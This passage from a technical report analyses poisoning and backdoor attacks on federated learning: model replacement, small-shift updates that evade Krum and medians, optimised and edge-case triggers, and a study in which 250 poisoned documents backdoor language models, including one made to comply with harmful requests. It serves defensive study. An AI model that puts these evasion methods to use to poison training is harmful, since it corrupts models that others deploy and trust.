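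### How much the test conditions matter

Chen and colleagues made a similar argument about backdoors in March 2026 and tested it on images, text and tabular data. They simulated 100 participants, of whom between 1% and 10% were malicious, selected 10 per round and combined their updates by plain averaging. In the "ideal" setting, participants had similar data and equally reliable machines. In the "practical" setting, their data differed, some did less training and some failed to upload their updates.

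In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets. In the practical setting, success depended heavily on the attack and the data, and adding malicious participants didn't always raise the success rate. On a set of hospital discharge records, three of the four attacks had low success rates at every number of attackers. The fourth, EdgeCase, was consistently effective. It plants its backdoor in rare inputs that honest participants are unlikely to have. Several attacks also remained effective on ordinary photographs, film reviews and news articles.

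Some successful attacks would have been easy to notice. On a set of shopping records, an attack called DBA, which splits the trigger among several attackers, reached a high success rate at one of the attacker counts tested, but the model's accuracy on normal inputs collapsed. EdgeCase on the hospital records is more worrying because it barely reduced accuracy on normal inputs.

Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier research substantially overestimates the risk, and blame unrealistic assumptions about participation as well as data. Their experiment tests only some of these assumptions, because its two settings differ in data, devices and connections, but not in how many participants are malicious or how the coordinator selects them. The results therefore show that differences between participants can weaken backdoors, but they don't measure the effect of random selection. Even the "practical"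 attacker in the study controls at least 1% of participants, 100 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for whole-device control.

The paper also leaves out its results on untargeted attacks, calling those results incomplete. Its software includes such attacks, but the paper gives no evidence on whether realistic conditions weaken them.

Only three of the 14 platforms listed in the same paper have an aggregation rule designed to resist poisoning. IBM FL has Krum, which picks the update most similar to the others. Alibaba's FedScope and the research simulator Flower offer both Krum and a related rule called Bulyan.

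### Fake participants

An attacker may be able to control many participants without breaking into anyone's phone. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, agree that compromising a large fraction of real participants is impractical in production. But they argue that an attacker can run many simulated Android phones on a laptop and register each as a participant, a form of Sybil attack. Their attack requires only fake participants with access to the shared model, and they conclude that federated learning is "considerably less robust than previously thought".

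Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already keep out fake accounts. They say that if an attacker can operate millions of them, the provider should fix its identity checks before using federated learning. So the two groups disagree mainly about how well providers check who is joining.

In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) conclude that each side is right about different systems. They expect attackers to control less than 1% of participants in well-protected systems such as Gboard and Siri, where every malicious participant must be a compromised real device. In apps built on less secure third-party software, or systems open to social media accounts, fake participants could exceed 10%. Internet-connected cameras and routers fall in between, since attackers can already buy access to large numbers of hacked ones. An attacker could also compromise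 a few real devices and use their data to generate convincing data for many fake participants.

*XFED* (2026) proposes another way for an attacker to control a large share of the training. Malware could infect many devices, each of which would then create its own harmful updates without contacting the others. The paper describes this as more realistic than using fake participants and cites real cases of silent malware, but those cases don't show that anyone has used malware to poison training.

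A defender should start with what it costs an attacker to add one fake participant. Because fakes also enlarge the total, an attacker who wants a share $q$ of a system with $H$ honest participants must add $qH/(1-q)$ fakes. Making up 10% of a system would take about 3.9 million fakes if it had 35.5 million honest phones, and ten if it had 90 honest participants.

### Small consortia

Random selection offers little or no protection when a few institutions train together, because most or all of them take part in every round. If all ten hospitals in a group take part and one is malicious, it has a tenth of the weight in every round when they hold equal amounts of data, and more if it holds the most. It is more useful to estimate how many institutions an attacker could take over, since percentages such as 0.01% are meaningless with so few participants.

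*Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* (2026) simulates such a group, with 12 vendors training an intrusion detector and 67% of them taking part in each round. With no attackers, the detector caught about 90% of intrusions. When 20% of the selected vendors were malicious, or one or two of the about eight in each round, it caught 61% under plain averaging. The data were synthetic, so the drop may be larger or smaller in a real consortium.

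Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical when the participants are institutions such as banks or hospitals. These participants sign contracts and employ professional staff, and an attacker would have to maintain access to one of them for a long time. The researchers therefore tested only data poisoning by the institutions' own customers or patients, and found that it had a negligible effect even with plain averaging.

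That result applies to a few dishonest patients among many honest ones, but not to a hospital administrator who can replace the whole update. Contracts make such an attack less likely but don't limit the damage if it happens. A consortium should plan for an attacker who fully controls the systems of at least one member, and of more if several members share a software supplier or outside administrators.

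### Open networks

In a network that anyone can join, the attacker's share depends on how many machines the attacker is willing to pay for and how the network chooses among them. If all 330 machines in the Agora run were honest, for example, an attacker could have controlled a tenth of the total by adding 37 more.

The danger may be greater than even that share suggests, because an attacker who put all its machines on one stage of Agora's model could control much more than a tenth of that stage. In Covenant-72B, an attacker could earn good scores from the validator by submitting honest work before attacking. For such networks, a defender should estimate the attacker's budget, then work out the largest share of any one round or stage that budget could buy.

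## How poisoned updates damage or redirect a model

Once an attacker controls a participant in a training round, the damage depends on what that participant sends. Making the model worse is easier than redirecting it, because almost any wrong update will do. The hard part is sending one the coordinator won't reject.

### Crude attacks

The simplest untargeted attack reverses an honest update. The participant trains normally, then flips the sign of every number in the update and often multiplies the result, as with the −11 among nine +1s. Sending random numbers also works, and it does more harm late in training, when honest updates vary less. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of poisoning attacks, notes that both methods need little computation and no knowledge of the other participants. But aggregation rules based on medians or on distances between updates handle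 both attacks well, because the poisoned updates are so far from everyone else's.

### Small shifts inside the normal spread

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed in *A Little Is Enough* that an attacker can succeed by making small changes to many parameters, round after round. They measured the changes in standard deviations, which describe how widely honest values spread around their average. Early defences had assumed that an attacker had to change at least some parameters by a lot.

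One experiment tested how large a shift does damage by shifting every participant's parameters by the same number of standard deviations and recording the best accuracy the model reached.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Accuracy on handwritten digits | Accuracy on small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5 | 77.8% | 17.5% |

A shift of half a standard deviation cut accuracy on the photographs by more than half. A shift of that size is unremarkable, since about 60% of normally distributed values lie farther than that from the average.

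The attack is even harder to see in a whole update than in a single parameter. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and honest updates have a standard deviation of 0.001 in each. The distance between two updates is the square root of the sum of their squared differences, so an honest update lies about

$$\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001^2} = 1.0$$

from the average. An attacker sends the average itself, shifted by half a standard deviation in every parameter. That update lies only

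$$\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0005^2} = 0.5$$

away. The harmful update looks more typical than the honest ones, because each honest update has random noise in all million parameters and the attacker's has none.

In this example, two honest updates are typically about 1.4 apart, while an honest update and the harmful one are about 1.1 apart. A rule that selects updates close to the others, as Krum does, will therefore tend to select the harmful one.

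Medians have a related weakness. For example, nine honest participants might send the updates 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −4, whose average and median are both +1. Three attackers then join, and each sends −2, a value that an honest participant also sent. The average falls to +0.25 and the median to −0.5, so only the median now moves the model the wrong way. The attackers succeed only because four honest participants also sent values of 0 or less.

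Baruch and colleagues found the same pattern in training. When a fifth of the participants were malicious, the photograph model lost 28% of its accuracy with plain averaging and 66% with Krum. Averaging dilutes a small shift, since most of the updates are honest. But averaging is no safer overall, because an attacker can still ruin the average with one very large update.

The attacker can do this without seeing anyone else's updates. It can train honestly on the machines it controls and use the results to estimate the average and spread of honest updates. This works best when all participants have similar data, as they did in these experiments. When their data differ, the estimate is worse, but honest updates also vary more, so a malicious update can be further from the average without standing out.

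One later attack, described by Zhang and colleagues, searches for the largest harmful change that keeps an update no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Another copies one honest participant's update exactly, so no check on the update alone can catch it. The copy gives that participant's data too much influence and everyone else's too little.

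A third attack exploits the fact that many robust aggregation rules guarantee only that their result lies within some distance of the average of the honest updates. Suppose the honest average for one parameter is +0.2, and the rule guarantees a result within 0.5 of it. A result of −0.3 meets the guarantee but moves the parameter in the wrong direction. Such reversals become more likely near the end of training, as the honest average shrinks.

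### Why a steady bias adds up

The attacker's shift points in the same direction every round, so it accumulates, while the random noise in honest clients' updates changes direction from round to round and mostly cancels out.

Suppose the coordinator averages 100 updates per round in the million-parameter example, and 10 of them carry the same shift of half a standard deviation. The noise from the 90 honest updates moves the average by about $\sqrt{90}/100 \approx 0.095$ standard deviations. The shift moves it by $10 \times 0.5/100 = 0.05$, about half as much, so it is hard to distinguish from noise in a single round. Over $T$ rounds, the noise adds up to about $0.095\sqrt{T}$ and the shift to $0.05T$. The two are about equal after four rounds, and after 100 rounds the noise has moved the model by about 0.95 and the shift by 5.

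The real drift would be smaller, because honest participants compute each update from the current model and so partly correct the error. But they may never correct it fully. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved this for every rule that ignores which participant sent what in earlier rounds, including Krum and the median. If there are enough participants, some training problem exists on which the model's error stays above the best possible error by at least an amount proportional to

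$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

however long training lasts. Here $\delta$ is the malicious share of participants, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of honest gradients, and $\mu$ measures how steeply the error rises around the best model. More noise gives the attacker more cover. A flatter error surface gives honest participants less of a slope to follow back.

The attacker has to keep pushing the model in one direction. Xie and colleagues measured two earlier attacks that often reversed direction between rounds, and found that much of their effect cancelled out.

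A coordinator can use the same arithmetic against the attacker by averaging each participant's updates over time. After 100 rounds, an honest participant's average lies about 0.1 from the true average, while the attacker's still lies 0.5 away. Karimireddy and colleagues base their defence on such a running average, called momentum. The method needs the same participants to return round after round, so it suits ten hospitals better than a fleet of phones. It also works less well when participants' data differ, because a hospital with unusual patients also has a steady bias.

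### Why a backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact

An attacker who plants a backdoor usually wants the model to succeed, because nobody will deploy a bad one. It therefore trains its copy on normal examples $D$ and on triggered examples $B$, which carry the labels it wants, and looks for parameters $w$ that give a small total error:

$$\min_w \; \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell(w;x,y) \;+\; \sum_{(x',y')\in B} \ell(w;x',y')$$

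The sum over $D$ keeps ordinary accuracy high, and the sum over $B$ installs the backdoor. The two rarely conflict, because triggered inputs are a tiny fraction of possible inputs and large neural networks have spare capacity. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) planted ten backdoors in a word-prediction model at once. Each worked at least 90% of the time immediately afterwards, and accuracy on ordinary text fell by less than 1%. Testing can't reveal such a backdoor unless it includes the trigger, which only the attacker knows.

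Theoretical results also suggest that backdoors are hard to rule out. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a normal model gets it wrong. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) proved that, under mild conditions, a small change to the parameters of a model with adversarial examples can give it a backdoor. The smaller the alteration that fools the model, the smaller the change to the parameters needs to be. The paper also proved that detecting backdoors is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. A defender may still find particular backdoors, but this result makes a general-purpose detector unlikely.

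### Replacing the whole model in one round

In the earlier example with ten participants, an attacker who wanted the average update to equal $U$ had to send $10U - 9$, which required knowing that the other nine updates added up to 9. Near the end of training, honest updates mostly cancel, so their sum is close to zero. The attacker can then send $10U$ without knowing the other updates, and the average will be close to $U$.

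Bagdasaryan and colleagues built their attack, model replacement, on this fact. The attacker trains a backdoored model $X$ and sends

$$\Delta_a = \frac{N_t}{n_a}\,(X - w_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the current model and $n_a/N_t$ is the attacker's weight in the average. Averaging multiplies the update by $n_a/N_t$, which cancels the scaling and leaves $X - w_t$. The coordinator adds that to $w_t$ and gets approximately $X$, so everyone receives the attacker's model in the next round. The attacker doesn't need to know its exact weight, since smaller scaling factors also worked well.

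In an image test, the coordinator picked 10 of 100 participants per round. One attacker, picked once, immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on ordinary images. Training on poisoned data without scaling up the resulting update did not plant the backdoor in a single round.

In the word-prediction test, 8 malicious participants out of about 80,000 were enough for an average success rate of 50%. Ordinary data poisoning needed 400 to match that rate according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of participants (about 2,000) according to its results section. On either figure, scaling made each malicious participant at least 50 times as effective.

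A limit on the size of updates blunts this attack because scaling produces a very long update. If $X$ lies 0.5 from the current model and ten participants count equally, the attacker has to send an update of length 5. The coordinator can shorten any update longer than a limit $M$ without changing its direction:

$$\Delta_k \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\Delta_k}{\max\left(1,\; \lVert\Delta_k\rVert / M\right)}$$

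Here $\lVert\Delta_k\rVert$ is the length of the update. One participant in ten can then move the model by at most $M/10$ per round.

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested limits on the length of updates, using handwritten digits and 30 participants per round. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 mitigated the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, even with an attacker in every round, but a limit of 5 did not mitigate it.

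The coordinator can't set the size limit much below the size of honest updates without slowing training, so an attacker can always send an update as large as a big honest one. The attacker can also account for the limit while training its own model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues add a penalty for anything the coordinator would consider unusual, and Wang and colleagues keep the attacker's model within a chosen distance of the current shared model.

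### Repeated poisoning at normal size

An attacker who frequently takes part doesn't need to scale its updates. Each one can move the model slightly towards the backdoor, and these shifts add up, as the steady bias did. Such an update has a normal length, and it points in much the same direction as honest updates because most of the examples used to compute it are normal.

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoors, compared a scaled, one-round attack with a repeated, unscaled one on photographs. Limiting the size of updates cut the scaled attack's success rate from 99% to zero, but cut the repeated attack's only from 58% to 49%.

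The gradual approach requires more malicious participants and more time. In that benchmark, a tenth of participants were malicious, and Sun and colleagues found backdoors worked less well when the share fell below 1%. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) still describes gradual poisoning by several participants as more realistic than model replacement, which assumes a more powerful attacker. It adds that a backdoor planted by a single participant may fade as training continues.

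*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off for the attacker in how far malicious updates lie from honest ones. Distant updates are easy to detect or limit. Close ones get through, but they leave a weaker backdoor that some further training on clean data can remove. If a defender uses only filtering or only further training, the attacker can choose the distance which that defence doesn't handle. Even against both, updates at an intermediate distance may be subtle enough to get through and still leave a backdoor strong enough to survive.

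### Fixed, natural and optimised triggers

A fixed trigger is a pattern that the attacker chooses in advance, such as a white square in the corner of a picture. It is easy to make, but the attacker has to add it to the input every time. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that this makes the attack weak, because someone who can alter the input could use an adversarial example instead of poisoning the training.

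A natural trigger works without any change to the model's input. For example, if the model that interprets a car's camera images has been poisoned to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign, the attacker could make every affected car react to billboards that are already up.

Wang and colleagues introduced edge-case backdoors, which use rare natural inputs as triggers. They made one model label pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and another classify positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. Such mistakes are hard to correct or detect because few honest participants or test sets have examples of these inputs. The harm can fall mostly on small groups, such as people in a traditional costume that the model has seldom seen. Filtering out unusual updates may harm those groups further, because it can also remove honest updates trained on rare data.

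An optimised trigger is a pattern that the attacker computes from the current model. The attacker searches for a faint pattern that already shifts the model's predictions somewhat towards a label such as "bird", then uses poisoned updates to strengthen the effect. With an arbitrary trigger, such as a white square, the attacker would have to teach the model the whole link to "bird".

Dao and colleagues compared the three kinds under plain averaging, with attackers repeatedly sending unscaled updates. A3FL and IBA are attacks with optimised triggers. The table gives the average success rate near the end of the attack, and the number of rounds it stayed above 50% during the 300 rounds of training after the attack stopped.

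| Trigger | Photographs: success | Photographs: rounds lasted | Handwritten characters: success | Handwritten characters: rounds lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58% | 263 | 65% | 48 |
| Rare natural inputs | 47% | 0 | 92% | 198 |
| Optimised (A3FL) | 97% | 299 | 60% | 40 |
| Optimised (IBA) | 100% | 299 | 98% | 299 |

No kind of trigger is best everywhere, although IBA did best in both tests. The paper says that edge-case backdoors generally outlast fixed patterns, but its figures for photographs don't show this, because the edge-case attack barely reached 50% at its peak and so had a lifespan of zero by this measure.

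The results for optimised triggers overstate what poisoning achieved. On the photographs, IBA's trigger already worked up to 60% of the time before the attacker sent any poisoned updates. Much of its success, and probably of its persistence, comes from weaknesses the model would have had without poisoning. A defender should therefore test the same trigger on a clean model before blaming the updates, and shouldn't expect a better aggregation rule to remove the problem. A3FL's optimised trigger had a weaker result on the handwritten characters, which Dao and colleagues attribute to the small greyscale pictures leaving less room for a hidden pattern.

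### What makes a backdoor last

Honest participants' updates unintentionally overwrite a backdoor over time. The speed depends mainly on whether those updates change the same parameters the attacker changed.

Rare triggers last longer for this reason. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor triggered by a striped wall behind a car worked better than one triggered by green cars, probably because green cars are more like the honest participants' own pictures. In their word-prediction model, 94% of the parameters describe individual words, and participants update only the words that occur in their own data. If nobody else types the trigger phrase, other participants' updates barely change the backdoor.

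Attackers also need a smaller update to plant a rare trigger than a common one. To make the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", the attacker needed an update of length 53. When the phrase ended with the much less common "tastes" instead of "is", a length of 27 was enough.

The timing of an attack also affects how long a backdoor lasts. Early in training, honest participants are all learning the same common patterns, so their combined update is large and soon erases a backdoor. Near the end, their updates mostly cancel out, and a backdoor planted then can remain for a long time. Production models often keep training after deployment, which gives an attacker many chances to join at this late stage.

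Some attacks target particular parameters. Neurotoxin, which Zhang and colleagues describe, writes the backdoor only into parameters that honest participants rarely change. In tests by Dao and colleagues, the benefit of this targeting depended on the malicious participants all training on the same data. When their data differed, they tended to pick different parameters, some of which honest participants also used.

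The server learning rate, a number the coordinator can multiply the combined update by before applying it, also affects an attack. Dao and colleagues found that with a higher rate, the model learned a backdoor faster, but honest updates also erased it faster once the attack stopped.

A backdoor may return after it seems to have gone. In the image tests by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the backdoor's success rate dropped soon after a one-round attack, then rose again without further updates from the attacker. Their explanation is that the first few honest updates moved the model away from the attacker's version, and later ones led it to a different version that also contained the backdoor. A single test that finds no backdoor shortly after a suspicious round is therefore weak evidence that the model has recovered.

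### Poisoned data and honest software

In the attacks described so far, the attacker writes its own update or changes how its computer trains. Data poisoning alters the training data while the official software runs normally, so neither proof that a machine ran the approved program nor repeating the calculation on the same data would expose the attack.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that training on poisoned data was a weak attack, because averaging cancelled most of the backdoor and honest updates soon erased the rest. Wang and colleagues showed that it can work if inputs like the poisoned examples are rare enough in other participants' data. The participant may not be malicious, since a hospital that buys a contaminated set of scans would send the same update as one that contaminated the scans itself.

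### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that the percentage of a language model's training text that is poisoned hardly affects whether an attack works. This matters because language models train on so much text that poisoning even a small percentage of it would be a huge task. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

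The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

A similar pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later and much shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

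All of this training was centralised, so the study doesn't show that 250 malicious participants, or one participant holding 250 poisoned documents, could backdoor a federated model. The finding should carry over if the machines exchange gradients after every step and the coordinator takes a plain average, because the calculation is then the same as training on one large batch in one place.

Federated averaging is different, because each participant takes many training steps alone before the coordinator averages the results. Souly and colleagues did not test this setting. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of steps on poisoned examples, one after another, to learn a backdoor. Averaging separately trained copies might interrupt that process. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that data poisoning worked poorly when the updates weren't scaled up, which suggests that it does.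 But they used much smaller models, so their results don't settle the question for large ones.

The study applies more directly to projects that train on public text, where an attacker can plant a backdoor by getting a few hundred documents into that text, without controlling any participants. Honest participants will download the documents, train on them correctly and send updates that carry the backdoor. Estimates of how many participants an attacker could control, like those in the previous section, don't cover this route.

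The figure of 250 documents shouldn't be used as a safety threshold, because it applies to one simple behaviour and more complicated ones may need more or fewer. A second backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened it, at a speed that varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted during the main training would survive the safety training that developers normally add afterwards.

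## Choosing a rule for combining updates

The aggregation rule is the coordinator's first chance to limit a harmful update. Robust rules handle attackers who send extreme values, but none can fully stop attackers whose updates stay within the range of honest ones.

This example shows how the main rules differ. Ten participants train a model with one parameter, and their updates have equal weight. Eight are honest and send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. In a gross attack, the other two both send −10, and the average of all ten falls to −1.2. In a subtle attack, they both send 0.8, and the average falls only to 0.96. In the formulas below, $n$ is the number of updates in the round, $f$ is the number of malicious ones and $d$ is the number of parameters.

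### Limiting the size of each update

The simplest defence is the size limit from the previous section, often called norm bounding. The coordinator shortens any update longer than $M$, then takes the average. With a limit of 1.2, the size of the largest honest value, each −10 becomes −1.2 and the average is 0.56. The model moves in the right direction at about half speed. The limit has no effect on the subtle attack.

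A coordinator could discard long updates instead of shortening them. Sun and colleagues point out that this gives no extra protection against an attacker who knows the length limit, because that attacker will send an update just inside it. They also tested adding random noise to the shortened updates, using much less than a privacy guarantee would need.

Limiting the size of updates takes about as much computation as averaging, proportional to $nd$, and the coordinator doesn't need to know how many participants are malicious. It does need to choose a sensible value for $M$, which is harder when honest participants disagree. In the ten-value example, attackers would need more than 45% of the updates to reverse the average. But the nine honest values from the start of this report ranged from 6 down to −4 and averaged +1. With $M = 6$, the smallest limit that leaves them all unchanged, two attackers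 who each send −6 pull the average down to −0.27.

### Medians and trimmed means

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. If $\Delta_{k,j}$ is participant $k$'s value for parameter $j$, the result for that parameter is

$$u_j = \operatorname{median}\left(\Delta_{1,j},\ldots,\Delta_{n,j}\right)$$

In the gross attack, the two middle values are 0.9 and 1.0, so the median is 0.95. It would still be 0.95 if the attackers had sent minus a million. The subtle attack also gives 0.95.

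The trimmed mean removes the $c$ largest and $c$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the set $R_j$ of participants whose values remain:

$$u_j = \frac{1}{n-2c}\sum_{k\in R_j}\Delta_{k,j}$$

Removing two values from each end gives 0.95 under both attacks. The coordinator has to set $c$ to at least the number of attackers. With $c=1$, one of the two −10s remains after trimming, and the result is −0.4.

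Both rules sort $n$ values for every parameter, so their cost grows as $dn\log n$. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses them for participants whose data come from the same source. If each participant has $N$ examples and a share $\alpha$ of participants is malicious, the trimmed mean's error is of the order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{Nn}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, and no rule can do better than that order. The median adds a term of $1/N$, which matters most when many participants hold few examples each. In return, it needs weaker assumptions about how extreme honest values can be.

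Taking the median of each parameter separately can discard what honest participants have learned. Suppose three honest participants send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median is 0 for every parameter, so the model learns nothing. In a word-prediction model like the one in the previous section, where participants update only the words in their own data, a median would leave most rare words untrained.

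### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum compares whole updates and picks one of them. Each update gets a score, which is the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, a set written here as $C_i$:

$$\text{score}(i)=\sum_{j\in C_i}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2$$

The coordinator uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

With ten updates and two attackers, Krum scores each update against its six nearest neighbours. In the gross attack, an honest 1.0 scores 0.08. An attacker's −10 is close to the other attacker's update, but its next five neighbours are all more than ten away, so it scores about 596. Krum picks 1.0. In the subtle attack, three updates now sit at 0.8, close enough to 0.9 to lower its score to 0.05. Krum picks 0.9, so the attackers change the result even though neither of their own updates is selected.

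Blanchard and colleagues, who proposed Krum, explain why the score ignores distant updates. If the coordinator picked the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, one attacker could send −100 and the other −10.2, the average of all ten values. The average minimises total squared distance, so the coordinator would pick −10.2.

Krum's guarantee has three conditions. The first is $2f+2<n$, which allows at most three attackers among ten participants. The second is that honest participants draw their data from the same source. The third is that the true gradient $g$ is long compared with the noise in honest updates:

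$$\lVert g\rVert > \eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise in each parameter, so $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient. The factor $\eta$ depends on the number of participants and attackers, and is 6 for ten participants and two attackers. The ten-value example meets the condition because six times its spread of 0.12 is about 0.7, which is less than the length of the true gradient. A large model may not meet it. In the previous section's million-parameter example, honest updates lay about 1.0 from their average, so the true gradient would have to be longer than about 6. If its length were 1, each participant would need more than 36 times as many examples per update to reduce the noise enough. The condition also becomes harder to meet late in training, as the gradient shrinks.

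Krum compares every pair of updates, which takes on the order of $n^2(d+\log n)$ operations, and then discards all but one. Multi-Krum instead averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. With $m=8$, it averages the eight honest values in the gross attack and gets 1.0. In the subtle attack, the honest values 1.2 and 1.1 have the two highest scores, so Multi-Krum drops them, keeps both attackers' values and gets 0.91.

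Engineers usually prefer Multi-Krum, but nobody had proved that it was robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They measure a rule by its worst-case error, which is the squared distance between its result and the average of the honest updates, divided by the variance of those updates. For ten participants and two attackers, their formulas put this number between 1.0 and 7.8 for Krum and between 1.3 and 4.4 for Multi-Krum with $m=8$. Multi-Krum has the better guarantee because its upper bound is lower, but the ranges overlap, so the proof does not show which rule has the better worst case for a group of this size.

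The original Multi-Krum needs $f<(n-2)/2$, where $f$ is the number of malicious participants and $n$ is the total number. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) changes one step so that the rule works whenever $f<n/2$.

### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point $z$ with the smallest total distance to all the updates. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) uses a weighted version:

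$$\min_z \;\sum_{k=1}^{n}\alpha_k\,\lVert z-\Delta_k\rVert$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ add up to one. Because the distances are not squared, a distant update has no more influence than a near one. The rule treats each update as a whole, so it avoids the problem with (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as their average.

No formula gives the geometric median directly, but the coordinator can approximate it with Weiszfeld's algorithm, which repeatedly takes a weighted average of the updates. In each pass, an update's weight is $\alpha_k$ divided by its distance from the current estimate. A smoothing constant keeps the weight from becoming too large when that distance is close to zero. In the gross attack, starting from the average of −1.2, the first pass gives 0.35 and the second 0.81. Further passes bring the estimate to between 0.9 and 1.0,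 where every point has the same total distance to the updates. For one parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so 0.95 is again a reasonable answer. Each pass takes about as much work as averaging.

The rule fails when malicious participants hold at least half the weight, which can happen even when they are well under half of the participants. If participants are weighted by how much data they report, an attacker can gain weight by overstating its data. The coordinator should cap the reported amounts or use equal weights. Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend limiting how much data each participant can contribute, because this also defends effectively against poisoned data.

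### What the rules do to the same ten values

The table also includes centred clipping, a relative of the size limit that shortens each update's distance from an earlier estimate $v$ instead of its distance from zero:

$$v+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(\Delta_k-v)\,\min\left(1,\;\frac{\tau}{\lVert\Delta_k-v\rVert}\right)$$

The estimate can be the previous round's result. The table assumes $v=1.0$ and a radius $\tau$ of 0.2, so each −10 becomes 0.8.

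| Rule | Both attackers send −10 | Both attackers send 0.8 | Main cost | What the coordinator must set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −1.2 | 0.96 | $nd$ | Nothing |
| Size limit of 1.2 | 0.56 | 0.96 | $nd$ | The limit |
| Centred clipping | 0.96 | 0.96 | $nd$ | A starting point and a radius |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.95 | $dn\log n$ | Nothing |
| Trimmed mean | 0.95 | 0.95 | $dn\log n$ | Number to trim |
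| Geometric median | 0.95 | 0.95 | $nd$ per pass | Weights and smoothing |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.9 | $n^2d$ | Number of attackers |
| Multi-Krum, keeping 8 | 1.0 | 0.91 | $n^2d$ | Number of attackers and number to keep |

Every robust rule stops the gross attack from reversing the model's direction. Against the subtle attack, none does better than plain averaging, and Krum and Multi-Krum do clearly worse. An honest participant sent the same value as the attackers, 0.8, so no calculation on these ten numbers could identify the attackers.

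### What no rule can do

No rule that relies only on the updates can protect training when half or more of the participants are malicious. Suppose five participants send 1.0 and the other five send −10. The coordinator receives the same ten numbers whichever group is honest, so any rule gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in at least one.

A smaller malicious group still causes an error that no rule can remove. Suppose eight participants send 0 and two send 1. If the two who sent 1 are the attackers, all the honest updates are 0, and a robust rule must return 0. But the attackers might be two of the eight who sent 0. The honest updates are then six 0s and two 1s, with an average of 0.25, but the rule still returns 0 because its inputs are the same. By sending the same value as the majority, the attackers have kept two honest participants with unusual data from affecting the result.

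In this example, the squared error is one third of the honest variance. Bareilles and colleagues state the general result, which is that the worst case for any rule is at least

$$\frac{f}{n-2f}$$

times the honest variance. With 100 participants, the bound is 0.01 for one attacker, 0.33 for 20 and 12 for 48. At 50 there is no limit to the error.

The same trade-off affects the finished model. The previous section gave a limit for rules that ignore earlier rounds, caused by random noise in honest gradients. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved a broader one that applies to any training method, however long it runs and whatever it remembers. For some set of participants, the model's expected error stays above the best possible error by at least an amount proportional to

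$$\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

Here $\delta$ is the malicious share, and $\mu$ again measures how steeply the error rises around the best model. $\zeta^2$ measures heterogeneity as the average squared distance between an honest participant's true gradient and the mean of all honest participants' true gradients. Doubling the malicious share doubles this minimum error, and doubling the typical distance from the mean quadruples it.

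A large enough model may avoid this problem by fitting every honest participant's data at once. The honest gradients then all shrink towards zero, so disagreement disappears near the end of training and attackers can no longer disguise harmful updates as ordinary disagreement. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved that training can reach the best model in this case, provided that the disagreement is small enough for the share of participants who are malicious. A larger model doesn't help when honest participants need different answers to the same input, as keyboard users do when they finish the same phrase differently.

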